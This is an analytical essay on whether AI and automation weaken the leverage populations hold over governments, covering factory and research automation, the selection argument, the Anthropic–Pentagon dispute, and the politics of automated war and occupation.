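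A small workforce can still have great leverage if it controls something everyone needs. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers closed American ports from Maine to Texas. After three days the employers offered a 62 percent raise over six years, and the final contract restricted automation. Other strikes have achieved much less. In 2025 about 3,200 workers who build fighter jets and weapons for Boeing near St. Louis struck for more than three months. Boeing hired replacements, and the workers settled for terms not much better than those they had rejected. Samsung said that a strike by several thousand of its workers in July 2024 had not disrupted chip production, partly because its plants are highly automated.

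### Factories with fewer people

Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of them in China, according to the International Federation of Robotics. About 4.7 million were in operation worldwide, only about one for every hundred manufacturing workers. Most of these robots repeat a single task in a fixed place, such as welding car bodies, and cannot repair a transformer or wire a building.

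Weapons plants are automating too. A new factory in Mesquite, Texas, is supposed to make 30,000 artillery shells a month with about 350 workers, or more than 80 shells per worker. It was well behind schedule in 2025, when the army threatened to cancel the contract because the production lines were not ready.

The work of designing these machines and the AI that runs them is changing faster. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. People chose the tasks, and many projects take months, so the agents have not yet replaced half of the researchers. But the completion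 rate doubled in seven months, so it is risky to assume that a state will always need large numbers of researchers.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends this trend to research in general. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total thinking AI systems can do grows roughly twentyfold. If AI today did only 1 percent as much useful research as people do, it would overtake them within two years at that pace. This assumes that more computing can replace human judgment and that waiting for experiments does not hold up research. Both assumptions are safer in mathematics than in metallurgy.

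### Robots that build robots

Producing tanks takes more than research. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argue that physical production could also grow rapidly, in three stages. First, AI would tell human workers, even unskilled ones, exactly what to do, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace those workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar think the total stock of both could double in about a year at first, and faster as the technology improved. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

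A standard growth formula shows how much the one-year figure assumes:

doubling time in years = 0.69 / (share of output reinvested × output per unit of capital − share of capital that wears out)

In a rich economy today, a year's output is worth about a third of all the capital. People reinvest roughly a quarter of that output, and around 5 percent of the capital wears out each year. At these rates, the capital doubles in about 21 years. If people reinvested half of output, it would double in about 6 years. For it to double in one year, each unit of capital would also have to produce between four and five times as much as it does now.

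That is more plausible than it sounds. Much of today's capital is housing, which produces no machines, and many factories stand idle at night because few people want to work then. With unlimited labor, they could run around the clock. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* discusses a more detailed estimate based on *input-output tables*, which record what each industry buys from every other. According to this estimate, a self-replicating economy could double about once a year if labor were free, even with heavy regulation, and scarce raw materials would not be a hard limit.

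But free labor is a big assumption, because it requires robots that can do everything people now do in mines, power stations and chip plants, including unplanned repairs. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build robots since 2001, and its production lines can run unattended for weeks, but it still employs thousands of people and buys parts from suppliers who employ many more. The estimates describe how fast production could grow once such robots exist, but provide little information about when that will be.

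Even then the change would take time. If the number of robots that could each do a worker's job started at one million and doubled every year, it would take almost seven years to reach 100 million. Countries fighting a great-power war early in that period would still have to rely on human workers, though by the end they might not.

### Which needs are for millions, and which are for thousands

Governments still need millions of people, most clearly as taxpayers. As long as taxes on wages supply around two-fifths of government revenue, or two-thirds of US federal revenue, no great power can afford to have its population stop working. A long war also still takes millions of people to make and move weapons, as Russia's arms industry shows, and many builders and electricians to expand the factories and the power supply.

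Making advanced chips takes tens of thousands of specialists in any one country, while running data centers and developing the leading AI models take thousands. Rulers badly need these people but can pay them very well without giving anything to the rest of the population.

The need for workers is already shrinking in repetitive factory work and in routine programming and research. It is likely to shrink more slowly in construction, repair and shipbuilding, where every job is a little different. The government's need for workers' taxes could shrink faster than the need for their labor in any of these fields, because it can start funding itself from AI profits while millions of people are still working, if AI companies earn enough and the government is willing to tax them.

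## Whether rivalry protects people or rewards replacing them

Rivalry made rulers bargain with their people for the soldiers, workers and taxes they needed. If machines can supply the same military power more cheaply, rivalry gives rulers a reason to stop bargaining. The *selection argument* is that rivalry gives states that replace people with machines an advantage over those that do not.

### How the selection argument works

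When machines become cheaper or better than people at a task that decides wars, such as finding targets or making shells, one state hands the task over to them and gets more military power for its money. Its rivals copy it or fall behind. Once they have all switched, none needs citizens for that task, so citizens can no longer win anything by refusing to do it. The process repeats with the next task, even if no ruler wants a powerless population.

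Whether rivalry protects people therefore depends on how much military strength a ruler gains by spending on them rather than on machines. Suppose a government spends 10 on schools, health care and pay, and this adds 15 to its military strength because people work and fight better. If the same 10 spent on machines would add only 12, a rival that buys machines instead will be weaker. But if machines become cheaper and 10 spent on them adds 20, the government that spends on its people will be the weaker one, even though its people are as capable as before.

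Kulveit and colleagues apply the argument to both states and companies. They expect countries that rely on humans for defense, economic development or regulation to lose ground to countries that give AI more of this work. Firms that insist on close human oversight would also lose to firms that do not. People may start losing roles before machines can fill them. Workers who expect AI to take over a job have less reason to train for it, and employers have less reason to train them. The resulting shortage of skilled people is another reason to automate.

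This explains why a state would stop using people, but not why people would lose rights they already have. In 2021 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, offered an explanation that builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites accept democracy when they have little to fear from voters and much to fear from revolt. Industrialization gave elites less to fear from voters, who can divide up a landowner's estate far more easily than a car factory. Industrialists also gained from public schools because they needed educated workers. Industrialization made unrest more dangerous too, because it brought crowded cities, mass armies and long supply chains.

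Garfinkel thinks automation would reverse all this. Machines could put down protests, strikes would no longer matter, and elites would get no return on money spent on the public. A large class living on welfare payments might also vote for heavy redistribution, so elites would have more to fear from elections. He compares the present, between industrialization and widespread automation, to a valley where democracy happens to grow well. He put the chance at about four in five that a much smaller share of people will live in democracies in a thousand years, if people and states still exist then. That estimate relies heavily on how rare democracy has been over five thousand years, so it is little guide to the next few decades. His argument also hardly involves foreign rivals and would apply to a country at peace.

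They matter more in *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted. On this account, democracies spread partly because they outperformed dictatorships. One study in the review found that countries became about 20 percent richer per person after they democratized. Democracies have also won an unusually large share of their wars, perhaps because their leaders choose wars more carefully. And they have handled information better than dictatorships. Soviet planners, for example, could not process all the information they needed to run an economy.

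Von Knebel argues that AI could remove each of these advantages. AI systems could do the inventing in any country, an army of machines does not need loyal citizens, and an autocrat who cares nothing for privacy could collect everyone's data in one place. Autocrats may also be readier to use autonomous weapons before they are safe. Most of this is reasoning about what AI might do. The historical part has more evidence, but studies disagree on whether democracies innovate more. The review also sets revolutions aside, so it overstates how far elites granted democracy willingly.

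### Soldiers who can refuse

Rulers have a reason to automate their armies even without a foreign enemy. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways human soldiers and police restrain a government. A government that treats them, or the people they come from, too badly risks a coup, and individual soldiers can refuse orders.

On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government. The government had thousands of armed men ready in the city, but they did not fire, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. The secret police had about 90,000 staff and roughly twice as many informants to watch 16 million people. AI could do much of that watching with far fewer people. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* concludes that when a government needs fewer people for surveillance, policing and war, fewer people can stop it by refusing to cooperate,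 though someone still has to maintain and supply the machines.

A government that builds autonomous weapons out of fear of a rival may therefore end up with a force it can use at home, depending on the weapons. An underwater drone that hunts submarines is of little use against a crowd, like England's navy in Hintze's account. Small armed drones and software that tracks individuals are much better suited to domestic use.

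### What it would cost a state to stay generous

A government could keep supporting people it no longer needs. How badly this would hurt it in a race with a rival depends on whether the support grows with the economy.

In a hypothetical economy run entirely by machines, a year's output equals the value of all the machines, and 5 percent of them wear out each year. If a government reinvests 60 percent of output, the economy grows by 55 percent a year. If a rival that starts at the same size reinvests only 50 percent and gives 10 percent of output to its people, its economy grows by 45 percent a year and is only about half as large after ten years. But if the rival instead gives its people a fixed amount each year, equal to 10 percent of the first year's output, its economy never falls more than about 18 percent behind.

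So competition alone would not force a rich, automated state to let its people starve. But a state that let them share fully in the growth would be at a disadvantage, and in a close race even 18 percent could matter. Whether rulers would pay the fixed amount to people who could not demand it depends on politics, and Garfinkel's argument gives some reason to doubt that they would.

### Replies to the selection argument

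Falling behind is less dangerous than it was in early modern Europe, where states that lost wars often disappeared. Since 1945 conquerors have very rarely wiped out a state, and the great powers have nuclear weapons. A reader commenting on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* points out that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan put little pressure on American society to change, because losing them did not threaten its survival. Among great powers, then, selection works mostly through fear and imitation, so governments have more choice than the word "selection" suggests.

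States also differ in which resources they lack. John Severini, a doctoral student in government at Georgetown University, compares Ukraine and Russia in *War by Other Means* (2026). Ukraine is so short of people that a robot can be worth buying even if it fights worse than a soldier. Russia is readier to mobilize people but has trouble getting advanced chips, so it may prefer soldiers. The economic reasoning is sound, although Russian soldiers are no longer cheap because of the bonuses they now receive. But the difference between the countries can only delay automation. If the same work costs 3 with soldiers in one country and 10 in another, a machine that does it for 8 replaces soldiers only in the second country, but if the machine's price falls to 2, it replaces them in both.

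Automated forces may also fail in ways that a rival can exploit. In Ukraine, the optical fiber that protects drones from jamming also limits where they can go. Software can also fail on its own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). If a rival found a flaw shared by every copy of a program, a state that had dismissed its soldiers might have nothing to fall back on, but a state could also protect itself by using several different programs. Fear of failure is a good reason to keep many soldiers for now, and to keep experts who can find faults for much longer, but it does little to justify keeping millions of soldiers once the machines are reliable.

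A state that neglects its people may lose cohesion, as well as abilities it turns out to need. If workers stop training for jobs that machines cannot yet do, the state could be weak for years. Kulveit and colleagues note that ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to die out, because the communities that held them lost to others. In that sense, rivalry has protected people from the worst their own societies might do to them. Rivalry protects people in both ways only while a society's strength comes from them, so the protection would fade as machines replaced them.

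Even full automation would not obviously cure some weaknesses of narrow rule. Another reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that highly centralized governments suppress dissent until their leaders hear only flattery, have to delegate to subordinates who may turn on them, and handle succession badly. But these are dangers to the people at the top, and when such a ruling group falls, another equally small one can take its place.

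Von Knebel suggests that autonomous weapons might become cheap enough for rebels to own, which would give rulers a new reason to keep the public content. But the same review finds little connection between how well armed citizens are and whether their country is a democracy, which undercuts this idea. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007, but still needed NATO's aircraft to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011.

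Rivals could also agree on limits. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to restrict their battleships, and the treaty lasted until Japan left it at the end of 1936. But battleships are easy to count, while a drone that flies itself can look exactly like one with a human pilot, and a software update can turn one into the other. An agreement is the only response that could still protect people once machines can do everything, because it does not depend on people being useful. Voters would probably have to insist on one while they still have the power to. However, a ban on autonomous weapons would preserve the need for soldiers, but not for workers or taxpayers.

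### Companies as the state's new bargaining partners

Rulers who no longer need most citizens will still need whoever builds and runs the machines. Severini argues that leverage is therefore passing from citizens to firms. A company can refuse a contract or cut off a service, much as conscripts could dodge the draft, desert or mutiny.

One of his examples is Project Maven, an American military program that uses AI to help plan operations and find targets. It began as a $70 million contract, with $9 million set aside for Google. Google left in 2018 after employees protested. The program has since grown to $1.5 billion, of which nearly $800 million has gone to the data-analysis company Palantir. As such software becomes more complex, fewer people outside the company understand it well enough to check it, and replacing it gets more expensive.

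A government could take over a company it cannot do without. Severini thinks this would fail, because a leading AI company's most valuable asset is its ability to keep improving quickly. If the United States nationalized Anthropic, he asks, how many of its staff would stay when they could join another leading lab? This is a strong objection to nationalizing one company, but it assumes the others remain private. A government at war could take over all of them, or stop staff from leaving, as Britain did in essential industries from 1941. It would then face the old problem of supervision, since it is hard to tell whether a resentful researcher is really trying.

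### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tests Severini's view. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

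According to the California court, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24, 2026, that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that he had many other suppliers, none of whom would ever hold a veto over his department. He said that if Anthropic did not give in, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the Pentagon applied the label.

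Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the military's classified AI work had moved to other companies' models by September 10, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. He also said that soldiers preferred the newer ChatGPT models to Claude, though the ongoing lawsuit gave him a strong motive to say so. Still, the Pentagon took little more than six months to replace most of what Anthropic had supplied.

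Anthropic had some leverage while the change was under way. Severini notes that the military kept using Claude during its strikes on Iran. According to the court, the Pentagon continued negotiating with Anthropic immediately after blacklisting it, and by August the government was discussing work with Anthropic's new Mythos model.

Judges have disagreed about the blacklisting. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it, though it accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law. The majority held that the president and the defense secretary must decide how to balance the risks, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The dissenting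 judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the label "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May, Newsday reported.

War helped the government in court. In April the same appeals court had refused to suspend the label, weighing one company's financial losses against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published on November 20, the legal writer Samuel Morse expected the full court to agree to rehear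 the case.

A company's leverage, like a soldier's, seems to be limited by how hard it is to replace, and a company is not very hard to replace when several others make comparable models. If all of them had insisted on Anthropic's two restrictions, the Pentagon would have had a much harder choice, but Severini acknowledges that such coordination is lacking for now. Ordinary Americans had a stake in the outcome because one of the restrictions concerned surveillance of them, but they had no say in whether Anthropic held out.

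### Why Starlink gave its owner more leverage

Severini's argument works better for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. According to Severini, Musk denied Ukraine access to Starlink in the waters off Crimea, and both Ukraine and Russia have tried hard to keep using the service. Ukraine had no comparable network and no authority over an American company.

Even the Pentagon has had to haggle with SpaceX. Severini writes that during the recent war with Iran, the two argued over which subscription the military needed to control its drones, and the cost of each drone doubled. SpaceX gained money but no say over how the military used the drones. Washington also licenses SpaceX's satellites and is one of its largest customers, so it can push back in ways Kyiv cannot.

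### Drone pilots or executives

Drone pilots might gain leverage instead of the companies. A reader commenting on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that political rights spread when the most effective fighters form a large, educated and fairly prosperous class. Such a class is capable enough to organize and too big for rulers to know what it wants without holding a vote. The heavy infantry was such a class in Athens, and another reader adds the skilled rowers of the city's warships.

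The modern equivalent might be young, middle-class engineers with small attack drones. If these engineers determine who wins wars, the strongest states will be the ones they want to fight for. If the largest AI models do instead, a state has to please only tens or hundreds of executives and the thousands of engineers who work for them.

Ukraine offers some support for the view that rivalry protects people. Its drone crews do damage far out of proportion to their numbers, and many units have bought drones with donations and modified them in their own workshops. By Weber's reasoning, supplying their own weapons should strengthen these units' position.

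But the class is tiny. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces have roughly 17,600 people, about 2 percent of the army, and the government controls territory with about 29 million people. Other Ukrainian units also have drone crews, but even ten times as many people would be well under 1 percent of that population. A hundred Athenian warships needed about as many rowers as the Unmanned Systems Forces have people, and although some rowers were foreigners or slaves, Athens had only about 40,000 adult male citizens. A government can satisfy a group as small as Ukraine's drone crews with good pay and privileges.

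Another reader objects that effective fighters have also gone without political rights, since longbows and pikes threatened mounted knights centuries before modern democracy. In England, for example, a law of 1430 took the vote in county elections away from men whose land was worth less than 40 shillings a year, only fifteen years after longbowmen won the battle of Agincourt.

Drone pilots may soon lose whatever leverage they have. If software lets each pilot supervise dozens of drones, an army will need far fewer pilots and depend more on the people who write the software, many of whom work for private companies.

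## What automated war would still require of a population

Machines might one day supply the soldiers, taxes and munitions work that governments now get from their people, but they could not supply people's consent, in the sense of their willingness to endure a war. If future wars still hurt civilians, a government may depend on that consent even when it needs hardly anyone to fight or work. It is less clear that this would give people any power.

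### Why a war between machines might settle little

In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019), a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argues that war will still require human suffering even if machines do all the fighting. He starts from the standard puzzle of why two sides fight when most wars end in some kind of settlement that both would be better off reaching without fighting. They often fail to settle first because each has a reason to bluff, so neither knows who would win or how much the other would suffer before giving up.

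War could become more frequent if machines reduce the losses each side suffers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100 to each, and each thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning a war. If each side would suffer losses worth 15 in lives and money, each expects 60 − 15 = 45 from fighting, and they can divide the province so that both get more than that. If machines cut the losses to 5, each expects 55, and no division of the province can give both that much. The two states then go to war over a dispute they would once have settled by a deal.

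Gartzke also expects automated wars to settle less. Fighting ends disputes partly by showing what each side can do and how much it will bear. In a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, two planets fight by computer simulation, and citizens whom the computer counts as dead report to be killed. This would show how much each planet was willing to suffer, but not how good its weapons were. A war between robots would show whose machines were better, but losing only machines would be little proof of how much a government cared about the outcome. Its enemy might therefore still hope to outlast it.

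This argument assumes that the machines are expendable. Small drones are, but two great powers could also destroy each other's power stations, chip plants and data centers, and a government that depended on AI profits might lose much of its income within days. Gartzke accepts that wrecking a country's industry would hurt it badly. Attacks on such targets might settle much of a dispute without killing many people, so the argument best fits smaller wars fought with expendable machines.

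### One robot army, or two

When only one side has robots, the other can hardly win on the battlefield, because the stronger state replaces the machines it loses. Many weaker opponents will give in without a fight. Gartzke expects that those who care too much to give in will instead attack the stronger state's leaders, supply lines, allies and civilians. Such attacks might work, since a government that sends machines has shown that it dislikes casualties and may not care much about the war. In 1993, President Clinton decided to withdraw American forces from Somalia after 18 American soldiers died in Mogadishu.

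But those soldiers died on a mission that few Americans considered vital. An attack on civilians at home can make the public much more willing to fight. After al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on September 11, 2001, the American government went to war in Afghanistan within four weeks and stayed for twenty years.

When both sides have robots, one robot army may eventually destroy the other. The loser will probably accept defeat if the stakes are small, but it can also refuse and build more robots. The winner might then bomb the factories, which could be almost empty of people if robots run them. Gartzke points out that even a government with no robots or factories can refuse to give in. The winner then has to threaten something the loser values more than machines, which Gartzke expects to be people. The losing side has a reason to attack civilians even sooner, because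 it gains by moving the war off the battlefield, where it is outmatched.

Automation would weaken one old reason for killing civilians. Armies have starved, bombed and expelled populations partly because those people grew food, made shells and raised future soldiers. Gartzke notes that a victor over an automated state would have less need to do this. The victor could still hurt civilians to pressure their government.

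### Whether bombing civilians makes governments give in

Gartzke's main historical evidence comes from the Second World War. Britain and the United States built heavy bombers partly to avoid another trench war, but found that the bombers could rarely hit factories and ended up bombing whole cities. He argues that Japan's leaders kept preparing to fight after losing most of their military and industrial power, and changed course only after two atomic bombs.

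Broader comparisons support him less. Pape (1996), in *Bombing to Win*, studied more than thirty air campaigns and concluded that they succeed by defeating the enemy's military strategy, not by attacking its economy, people or leaders. Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, analyzed every attempt to coerce a country with air power between 1917 and 1999. Nineteen of the 53 attempts (36 percent) succeeded, according to figures quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). Success was more likely when the target's military was vulnerable, but the vulnerability of its civilians made no difference. Democracies were no easier to coerce than other states, although one might expect frightened voters to press their government to give in.

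These results may understate what hurting civilians can achieve, since attackers often resort to it when an enemy is unusually stubborn. Critics of Pape also point to Japan. Air University's *Bombing to Win* argues that punishing civilians ended the Pacific war, and cites the firebombing of Tokyo, which caused an estimated 100,000 civilian casualties. But Japan kept fighting for five months after that raid. The Soviet Union also invaded Japanese-held Manchuria on the day of the Nagasaki bombing, and historians still disagree about how much each event contributed to Japan's surrender.

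In Germany, bombing seems to have weakened people's loyalty without forcing the government to surrender. The Allies dropped conventional bombs with the destructive force of 230 atomic bombs, according to VoxEU's *How Allied bombing and propaganda undermined German morale during WWII*. In *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2020) compared treason trials with the bombing of more than 900 German towns and cities. Weather made some places easier to bomb, and they used this variation to separate the effect of the bombs from other differences between towns. Heavily bombed places saw noticeably more opposition to the Nazis, and fighter pilots from bombed-out cities performed worse. The number of trials also depends on how hard the police looked for traitors, which bombing may have affected. Even if opposition did grow, the regime kept fighting until Allied armies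 had overrun most of the country.

Bombing can also push people towards the other side. In South Vietnam, air strikes on civilian areas helped the Viet Cong gain control of those areas. More than four years of Russian attacks on Ukrainian cities and power stations have not made Ukraine surrender.

The record of past bombing gives little support to the idea that wars end only when enough civilians have died. It is consistent with Gartzke's prediction that governments will attack civilians, since they did so repeatedly in the twentieth century despite poor results. But it is an imperfect guide to automated war, because past bombing hit whole districts, while a drone that could find a particular minister or factory owner would threaten the people who make the decisions.

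A winner can also take what it wants without the loser's agreement. In 1991, more than five weeks of bombing failed to drive Iraqi troops out of Kuwait, but a ground attack did so in about 100 hours. A robot army could take land by force in the same way, but in most places it would then have to hold that land against people who did not want it there.

### Can robots hold a country?

Occupation has usually taken a lot of people. A common American rule of thumb is 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 600,000 for a country of 30 million. Iraq had roughly that population, and the United States never had as many as 200,000 troops there. Gartzke thinks the labor that occupation requires helped end European colonialism, because heavy bombers and submarines are "pretty poor at crowd control" and it became cheaper to let local strongmen govern.

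In *Democracy and Robots*, Gartzke expects ground robots to make occupation cheap again. If one operator could supervise ten robots that each patrolled as well as a soldier, 60,000 operators in another country could replace 600,000 soldiers on patrol. Gartzke warns of a second colonial era, because a state can make, buy or take what it wants, and it will prefer to take it when robots make that the cheapest option. He adds that the same machines would make it cheaper for governments to repress their own people.

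Readers of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* disagreed about whether this could work. One thinks no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless their owner was willing to kill or expel everyone. In this reader's view, the hard part of an occupation is convincing the conquered that the new government is legitimate, and robots are no better at that than soldiers. Without legitimacy, an occupier gets almost nothing out of a modern economy, and insurgents can keep it away from most of the country's resources.

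In 1943 Germany took more than a third of what France produced, although few French people considered German rule legitimate. The Germans relied on French officials, police and factory managers to run the country, and needed their cooperation much more than the consent of the general population.

Workers under occupation can sometimes make conquest expensive by refusing to work. In January 1923, French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region, to collect coal that Germany owed as reparations. Miners and railway workers refused to cooperate, deliveries collapsed, and the occupiers brought in their own staff to run the trains. In September the German government, which had been printing money to support the strikers, called off the resistance. Automated mines and trains would have spared the occupiers most of this trouble. Rio Tinto already runs driverless trucks and trains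 in Western Australia's iron ore region from a control center in Perth, about 1,500 kilometers away, though people still maintain them on site.

Sabotage would be harder to overcome. After the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, attacks kept the main oil pipeline from Kirkuk to Turkey closed for most of the next four years. Robots could guard the fence around a mine, but the pipeline, railway or power line that serves it may run for hundreds of kilometers.

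Another reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* replies that modern rivals may not want to occupy anything. In a war with the United States, China would only have to destroy enough ships, factories and expertise to control the Pacific, and would not need to send peacekeepers to Indiana. Israel might likewise be content if Iran kept its government but could never rebuild its air defenses. Neither attacker would need the consent of the people it had defeated. The first reader answers that such a war can limit a rival's power but cannot win territory or change the rival's politics. Destroying the enemy's forces may not achieve even a limited aim, since a small band of fighters can make a strait too dangerous for shipping.

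How well robots could hold a country therefore depends partly on how many people the occupier is willing to kill, which better technology does not determine, and partly on what the occupier wants. Gartzke makes an exception for knowledge work, which he thinks governments have to reward because they cannot get it by force. A captured chip plant would be worth little if its engineers fled or worked badly. An automated copper mine could keep producing, so people who live near valuable minerals would have less protection than people with rare skills.

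### Would voters restrain an automated war?

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that people who have to fight and pay for wars will be very cautious about starting them. If he was right, governments should find it easier to start wars that machines fight.

Surveys partly support Kant. In *Drafting Support for War*, Horowitz and Levendusky (2011) report a survey experiment in which conscription lowered Americans' support for war in several settings, and they attribute this to self-interest. Blankshain, Cohn and Kriner (2022), in *Citizens to Soldiers*, also found that people were less supportive of military action if they expected conscription. But calling up the reserves had no such effect, and people who expected to bear a personal burden were no less supportive than others. Blankshain and colleagues suspect that norms and values explain part of the difference. If people object mainly to forcing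 anyone to fight, a war without conscripts would avoid that objection, however many people it hurt.

Political loyalty also affects support for war. *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War* (2016) found that information about a draft did not change that support among Republicans.

These attitudes have had little visible effect on what governments do. Margulies (2024), in *Drafting restraint*, studied 177 states between 1816 and 2011 and found that those with conscription were no less likely to start military disputes. States with a larger share of their population in uniform were more likely to start them, perhaps because dangerous surroundings led them both to build large armies and to use them. Compared with volunteer armies of the same size, conscription seemed to restrain states only when that share exceeded about 4 percent, and it was 3 percent or less in more than 97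 percent of the country-years. For the United States in 2011, the model shows no real difference in the chance of starting a dispute that involved the use of force, at 22 percent with volunteers and 24.5 percent with conscripts.

One explanation is that public support matters only where a government needs a lot of it. In *Volunteer Militaries, the Draft, and Support for War*, Warren uses a mathematical model and finds that conscription leads to more war in political systems where leaders need only weak support to start one, while volunteer armies lead to more war where leaders need strong support.

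Governments can also protect the voters they care about most. Atkinson and colleagues found that before the United States introduced a draft lottery in late 1969, deaths in Vietnam were 32 percent higher for counties with uncompetitive elections than for counties with competitive ones. Under the lottery, the government could no longer shield useful voters, and the difference disappeared. American casualties also fell sharply, which Atkinson and colleagues attribute to a change of strategy prompted by the lottery. But Richard Nixon had begun withdrawing troops several months earlier, so the evidence that the lottery reduced total casualties is weaker than the evidence that it changed who died.

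Many Americans accept that soldiers sacrifice more than everyone else. In a survey by the Pew Research Center (2011), 83 percent said that military members and their families had made a lot of sacrifices since the September 11 attacks, while 43 percent said the same of the public. Of those who thought the military had sacrificed more, seven in ten saw nothing unfair in it.

Sauer and Schörnig (2012) argue in *Killer drones* that uncrewed weapons appeal especially to democracies because they seem to save money, protect soldiers and spare civilians. In 2011, 24 of the 34 countries known to have medium or large drones were democracies. But many of these were also rich, and Russia's use of drones in Ukraine shows that autocracies want them too. Sauer and Schörnig's case that such weapons lower the barrier to war is stronger. During the 2011 Libya campaign, the Obama administration argued that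 it did not need authorization from Congress, partly because no American ground troops were in danger. Voters may find such a war worthwhile, as Caverley's theory would predict.

That applies to wars a country can choose to avoid. But the people of a democracy will bear very heavy losses when an authoritarian enemy threatens their country's survival, according to *Domestic Institutions and Wartime Casualties*.

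Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Giants, Ethical Infants* (2026), by the American army officer Bradley Craycraft, extends the argument to large autonomous forces. Craycraft agrees that mass armies won people political rights, and adds that the public's grief and anger made leaders more careful about going to war. He argues that autonomous forces would cut the public off from the human cost, so governments could fight small wars indefinitely without answering for them. His history starts with the English longbow, but the longbow did not win most archers the vote. Margulies's results also cast doubt on how much mass armies restrained leaders. Still, Libya shows that his worry about small wars is reasonable.

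### Being exposed and being needed

Craycraft expects automation to hide war from the public, while Gartzke expects it to bring war to civilians at home. Both could be right about different wars. But even heavy civilian suffering does not by itself make people politically necessary to their government or give them power over it.

The siege of Leningrad endangered everyone in the city and probably killed more than 700,000 civilians. But the authorities rationed food according to how much they needed each person. In late November 1941, manual workers received 250 grams of bread a day, while office workers, dependents and children received 125. The city's endurance mattered a great deal to Stalin because it tied down German troops, but its people could not safely strike or protest, so he did not have to offer them anything in return.

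Londoners had more leverage in 1940. When German bombing began in September, the government did not want people to shelter in Underground stations. Thousands bought tickets, went down and refused to leave. Within weeks the government gave in, and it later installed bunks. It needed these people at work the next morning, and it could not arrest them all.

People's endurance gives them leverage when exhaustion could lead them to do something their government fears. Strikes and mutinies helped bring down the Kaiser in 1918. Germans suffered far worse destruction in 1945, but the Nazi police made organized resistance almost impossible, and the regime relied heavily on forced foreign labor.

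Automation would weaken the threat of strikes and revolts, but people who could still vote might remove a government that had brought air raids on them, or make it build shelters and compensate those who lost their homes. That power would come from their political institutions, and the war would do little to strengthen it. Governments at war can also postpone elections, as Ukraine has done and Britain did until 1945. By the selection argument, a state that could ignore its people's exhaustion might outlast one that could not, so rival states would have a reason to become less answerable to voters.

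An autocrat with a fully automated army and economy would have little military reason to care how much his people suffered. But that would also make them less useful to an enemy as hostages. Gartzke notes that it makes military sense to spare civilians who contribute little to a war or whose government does not value their lives. An enemy would do better to attack the ruler's data centers and power stations, though this would also harm people who relied on the same electricity. His people might face fewer deliberate attacks than the people of a democracy, but they would have no way to make him end the war.
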